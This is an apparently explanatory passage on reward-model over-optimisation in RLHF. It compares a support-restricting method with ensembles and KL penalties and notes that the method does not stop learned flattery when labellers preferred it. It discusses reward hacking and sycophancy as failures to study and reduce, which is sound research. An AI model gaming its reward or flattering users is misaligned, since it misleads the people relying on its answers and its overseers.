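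In their experiments, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as other methods, including ensembles of four reward models, over-optimised. With their method, the number stayed low and gold reward kept rising. They also tested KL penalties of several strengths, and over-optimisation began at smaller KL divergences with all of them than with their method. An unsupported response can be close to the reference model while a supported one is far from it, so a KL limit strict enough to exclude the unsupported response also excludes the supported one. A team that penalises unfamiliar text separately can use a smaller β.

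Another group, Ono and colleagues, got less consistent results. The method beat ordinary training in four of six settings, but on summaries with a 3-billion-parameter policy it won only 63% of comparisons, while ordinary training won 90%. This suggests that the restriction can also exclude good responses.

The method also doesn't correct reward errors in familiar text. If labellers preferred flattering answers, the comparison data contain plenty of flattery, every token of it has support, and the reward model scores it highly with confidence. The models in an ensemble would all score it highly, and SignCert-PO would compute a large radius. A larger β would slow both the drift towards flattery and the improvement in the answers. The remedy is to collect labels that penalise flattery, then choose β again for the new reward model.
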